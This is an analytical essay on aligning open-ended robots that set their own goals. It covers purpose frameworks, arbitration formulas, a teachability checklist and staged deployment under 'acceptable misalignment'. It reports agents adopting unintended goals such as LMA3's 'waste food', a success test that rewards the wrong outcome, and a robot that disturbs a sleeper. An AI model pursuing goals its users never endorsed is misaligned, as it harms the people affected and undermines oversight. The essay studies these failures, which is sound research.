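Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had already described this tension for a wider class of systems, those that use open-ended search. Such a search keeps producing new things instead of improving one thing toward a fixed target, and evolution is the standard example. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes an open-ended process will produce intelligence has to reward something else, such as survival. That makes the outcome harder to steer, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

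One proposal is to distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, the designer of a robot hand that sets its own goals may hope for a useful helper, but the algorithm may reward learning progress, and the hand may end up trying to water a lamp.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a fault. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet people use birth control and care about justice and art. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond evolution's incentives, so designers might even want agents to go beyond the incentives they are given. But the people in this analogy are judging their own departure. A robot's departure would also affect its owner, who, unlike evolution, has wishes and has to live with the robot's new goals.

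Natural examples give mixed evidence on whether people can steer such a process. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to fix. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore offer research questions and few firm recommendations.

Later writers disagree about how new the problem is. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration and suggests that existing remedies may carry over. One is safe exploration, which keeps a learner away from dangerous actions. Another is a penalty for side effects, which might teach an agent's hand not to knock over a lamp while reaching for a plant. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is less hopeful, because guidance that works early on can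 stop working as the system changes. It calls the alignment of such systems a distinct problem, since their values emerge from how the parts interact and not from a written objective. A comment on the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, which summarized the 2020 paper, leans toward the view that the problems are the same and only their difficulty differs.

Autotelic agents give some support to both sides. A success test that counts the wrong thing is an ordinary case of a badly written reward. But no person wrote LMA3's goal "waste food", so that goal did not come from a badly written specification.

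### Purposes above goals

Baldassarre and colleagues want robots to find their own goals within the limits of a *purpose*. A purpose is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it works. For the purpose "sort fruits into different containers", the robot works out specific goals on the spot. In one shop, these might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate. A purpose can also specify something to explore, such as "learn to manipulate fruit", or prohibit something, such as harming living beings. The prohibition might protect species that the designer had never heard of.

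The framework has three levels: people, the robot, and the place where the robot works. People have purposes and goals, and the robot has its own internal versions of both. The designer builds in some of the robot's purposes, called *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called *missions*, from people. A person and a robot are aligned on a purpose when their goals pick out the same states of the world. If the grocer counts a squashed banana in the basket as a failure and the robot counts it as a success, they are not aligned, even if they use the same words.

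This condition covers endorsement and the faithfulness of the success test, but not intelligibility, because the robot may store a purpose as numbers that no person can read.

In the formal version, the robot converts an observation o into a point f(o) in some space of descriptions, and a utility function U gives every point a value. The purpose P is the set of points with a value other than zero, and the goal G_d in a particular place d is the set of observations there that fall within it:

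P = { e : U(e) ≠ 0 }

G_d = { o in d : f(o) ∈ P }

For the fruit, f might record only whether different kinds lie in different containers, so the same P fits every shop.

Negative values mark outcomes to avoid. Taken literally, though, the definitions include these outcomes in the goal, because any outcome with a nonzero value belongs to the purpose and therefore to the goal. One reward rule that Baldassarre and colleagues suggest gives a reward of 1 for any observation in the goal, so it would reward the robot for doing what it must not do. Another of their rules avoids this mistake by using the utility itself as the reward. Hindsight relabeling can go wrong in the same way when it turns a complaint into a goal.

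### Four smaller problems and an imaginary robot

Baldassarre and colleagues divide the autonomy-alignment problem into four.

- *Alignment*: do the robot's purposes match those of the people?
- *Arbitration*: which purpose comes first when two compete?
- *Grounding*: which states of this particular shop would satisfy the purpose?
- *Competence*: can the robot bring those states about?

How competent the robot must be depends on what the person wants. Someone who only wants a result needs the robot to have one reliable way to get it. Someone who wants the robot ready for later requests needs it to master as many of the outcomes that fit their purpose as possible, and in the paper, the score for this is the robot's average competence over all of them. If four outcomes fit a purpose and the robot achieves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the others never, it may meet the first standard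 but scores only 0.225 on the second.

On arbitration, Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, had earlier approached purpose as a matter of balancing a robot's drives. In the newer framework each purpose i has a priority π_i as well as its utility U_i, and the robot can choose among competing purposes with probability

Prob(i) = e^{β π_i U_i} / Σ_j e^{β π_j U_j}

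where a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend settling conflicts by changing priorities and leaving utilities alone, because changing a utility would also distort which outcomes the robot prefers within a purpose.

They illustrate this with a robot that shares a building with a person and a battery charger. Its built-in need to recharge has priority 2, and the user gives it a mission with priority 10: to be near a smiling person during the day. By day the robot visits the person and neglects its battery. At night it passes close to a sleeping person on one of its trips, because the mission didn't mention nights. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. After that, the robot visits by day, recharges when it needs to, and keeps away from people at night.

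The trials are hypothetical, and their outcome depends on the utilities chosen. If a visit and a badly needed recharge both have a utility of 1 and β is 1, the robot chooses to recharge about once in 3,000 decisions at first and still only about 5 per cent of the time after the correction. For the robot to choose recharging more than half the time, recharging must have over 2.5 times the utility of a visit. A user would have to know this in advance or find it out when the robot's battery ran out.

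The user also has to notice what the first instruction left out. Few people who ask a robot for company during the day would think to add that it should let them sleep, and the robot learns this only after it has approached someone who is asleep.

### Where language could enter

Baldassarre and colleagues list three ways for a robot to get its purposes, only one of which relies on language. A designer can build the purposes in. If a person and a robot share a general-purpose way of describing things, such as language, the person can state a mission. Or the robot can infer a mission from examples of outcomes that people liked, including outcomes it found by itself and then showed to someone for approval.

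Each of the three routes has a different weakness. Built-in purposes may not match what people want. Words are ambiguous, so a robot may need a lot of feedback before it interprets "tidy" as a person does. Examples require people to do the judging, and the robot has to infer the general purpose from a few cases. The sample descriptions in LMA3's prompt combined words and examples with little effort, but they included no prohibitions.

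Language could also help a robot invent purposes of its own. A robot whose purpose is to sort fruit may first need to learn to open doors, and it needs a space in which to represent that intermediate purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest language, processed by a language model, as a promising candidate for this space. IMAGINE and LMA3 do something similar with goals, but here each new purpose would have to serve an existing need or mission.

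### What it takes to be teachable

Sigaud and colleagues started from the interaction between user and robot, which the purpose framework barely covers. They observe that children learn by direct instruction, free play and guided play, in which an adult steps in to make the child's own discoveries more fruitful. They cite evidence from education research that guided play works best, and they want agents that can learn this way.

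Researchers drew up a checklist of 19 properties from studies of children and scored three systems against it. Some properties belong to the learner, such as setting its own goals, recognizing when someone is trying to teach it, and inferring what the teacher has in mind. Others belong to the tutor, such as tracking what the learner can do and keeping it interested. The rest concern the exchange between them, such as whether the learner can ask questions or show what it has understood.

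| System | Has the property | Has a first version of it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| DECSTR | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| GANGSTR with Help Me Explore | 11 | 1 | 7 |

The one system that uses no language scored highest, mostly because of how its tutor proposes goals. Its total is slightly inflated, since three of the 11 properties belong to the scripted tutor. None of the three systems can learn by watching someone, infer the intention behind a remark, or ask a question.

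GANGSTR drops whatever it was doing to pursue any goal the tutor proposes. Of the gaps that Sigaud and colleagues point out, this is one of the two that matter most for self-set goals. A more realistic agent would weigh the tutor's goals against its own, and different settings would make some agents more teachable than others, just as some children are. In the purpose framework, curiosity is another need with a numerical priority, so a designer could make a robot more or less teachable by changing that number.

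Second, in 2021 they knew of hardly any work on how an agent could learn whether a remark is favourable or unfavourable when that depends on attitude or nuance. Language models have since become good at recognizing complaints. It is harder to make a complaint affect what an agent does, and LMA3 failed to do this with "waste food".

### Which failures people can accept

All of these proposals try to bring the robot's goals closer to people's wishes. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong target, although two of them, Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, also worked on the purpose framework.

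The argument starts from the claim that full alignment is impossible. One way to achieve it would be to build a robot that is itself a moral agent. Some philosophers think this would require something like consciousness, and even then the robot might arrive at values other than ours. The other way is to give the robot a set of human values, which raises four difficulties. Someone must have the authority to choose the values. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. And nobody may be able to encode them with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

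Van Lier and colleagues then argue that even the closest possible alignment isn't enough, because a robot may still learn one thing that people find intolerable. They therefore ask when the remaining failures are acceptable, and compare the task to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder avoids great heights and hard ground. Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for accepting the risk that remains after all precautions.

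- It is *limited*. Besides the likelihood and severity of harm, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage can be undone and whether small harms add up.
- It is *justified*. A small risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or patients who had no say.
- Its assessment is *modifiable*. Some playground equipment now burns children because summers have become hotter, which its builders had no reason to expect.

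The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it doesn't fully define "acceptable". The three conditions are meant to complete the definition.

The impossibility argument is a much bigger problem for broad prohibitions, such as not causing harm, than for ordinary tasks. No robot can match the values of a whole society, because its members disagree, but a robot and a grocer may well agree completely about which fruit goes where. Baldassarre and colleagues left the detailed treatment of ethical constraints for later, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

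The robot that passed the sleeper shows what each adds. Its mistake was modifiable, because its behaviour changed when the user changed a priority and a utility. Whether the mistake was limited depends on the place, since waking a patient in intensive care may be worse than the nuisance of waking someone at home. The purpose framework hardly addresses justification. The sleeper need not be the person who gave the robot its mission, and the formula for arbitration can weigh two people's purposes but has no rule for whose should weigh more.

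### Four stages before the living room

Van Lier and colleagues would introduce such robots in four stages, as a controlled social experiment that people can stop.

1. *System alignment*. Developers test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see.
2. *Context alignment*. Experts who know a particular setting list what could go wrong there and decide whether the robot may enter, must stay out or needs more work.
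3. *Normative alignment*. The robot learns in an organization such as a museum or a hospital, where staff phase out unwanted behaviour. What remains becomes an "authorized envelope" that limits all later learning.
4. *Individual alignment*. Private owners may have the robot within that envelope, under rules like those for pets, with licences for some kinds and a service that removes dangerous ones.

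Van Lier and colleagues also use pets as their model for prediction. People live with dogs without sharing a dog's values because they have a fair idea of what a dog can and can't do. But a robot that keeps learning is harder to predict. Some of Eko's agents discovered a way of throwing that the island's designers didn't know about. A panel listing possible accidents would probably have missed it too, and van Lier and colleagues accept that panels will miss things.

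An envelope is in effect a large prohibition, so it has the same difficulties of choosing and encoding values as any other, which it was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to express it in a form that the robot can apply to behaviour nobody has seen yet, with a test for whether a new skill falls inside. The stages do improve on a single user's correction in one respect, because more people notice problems before the robot reaches a home.

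Language can mislead people in the first stage. Van Lier and colleagues list a human voice and the label "friend" among the features that can lead people to overestimate a robot. An agent that states its goals in fluent English may have the same effect, as LMA3 might have had with its narrow test for a tidy kitchen.

### What has run so far

Only the checklist by Sigaud and colleagues describes existing systems, and in each the tutor was a program in a simulated world. The trials in the purpose paper never took place, though van Lier and colleagues cite later work by Morelli, Romero and others (2025) on biasing a robot's open-ended learning through external guidance. The four stages are a plan, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would supervise them and which laws would enforce them. They also haven't worked out how the plan would apply to agents without a physical body, such as those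 built on language models.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed smaller experiments that would suit today's goal-inventing programs. In one, the program receives two lists of kinds of outcome and has to do well on the first without producing a good example of anything on the second. Researchers could run this experiment on the grid of 2,000 kinds of game that Davidson and colleagues searched, with some cells marked off limits. The test would measure control only over harms that someone had thought to list.

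In another experiment, researchers measure how predictable a system is by running it for a while, copying it, and seeing how far the copies drift apart when they continue with different random numbers. Cloos and colleagues did something similar without the initial run. They started thirteen agents from identical conditions and found that the agents divided their time differently.
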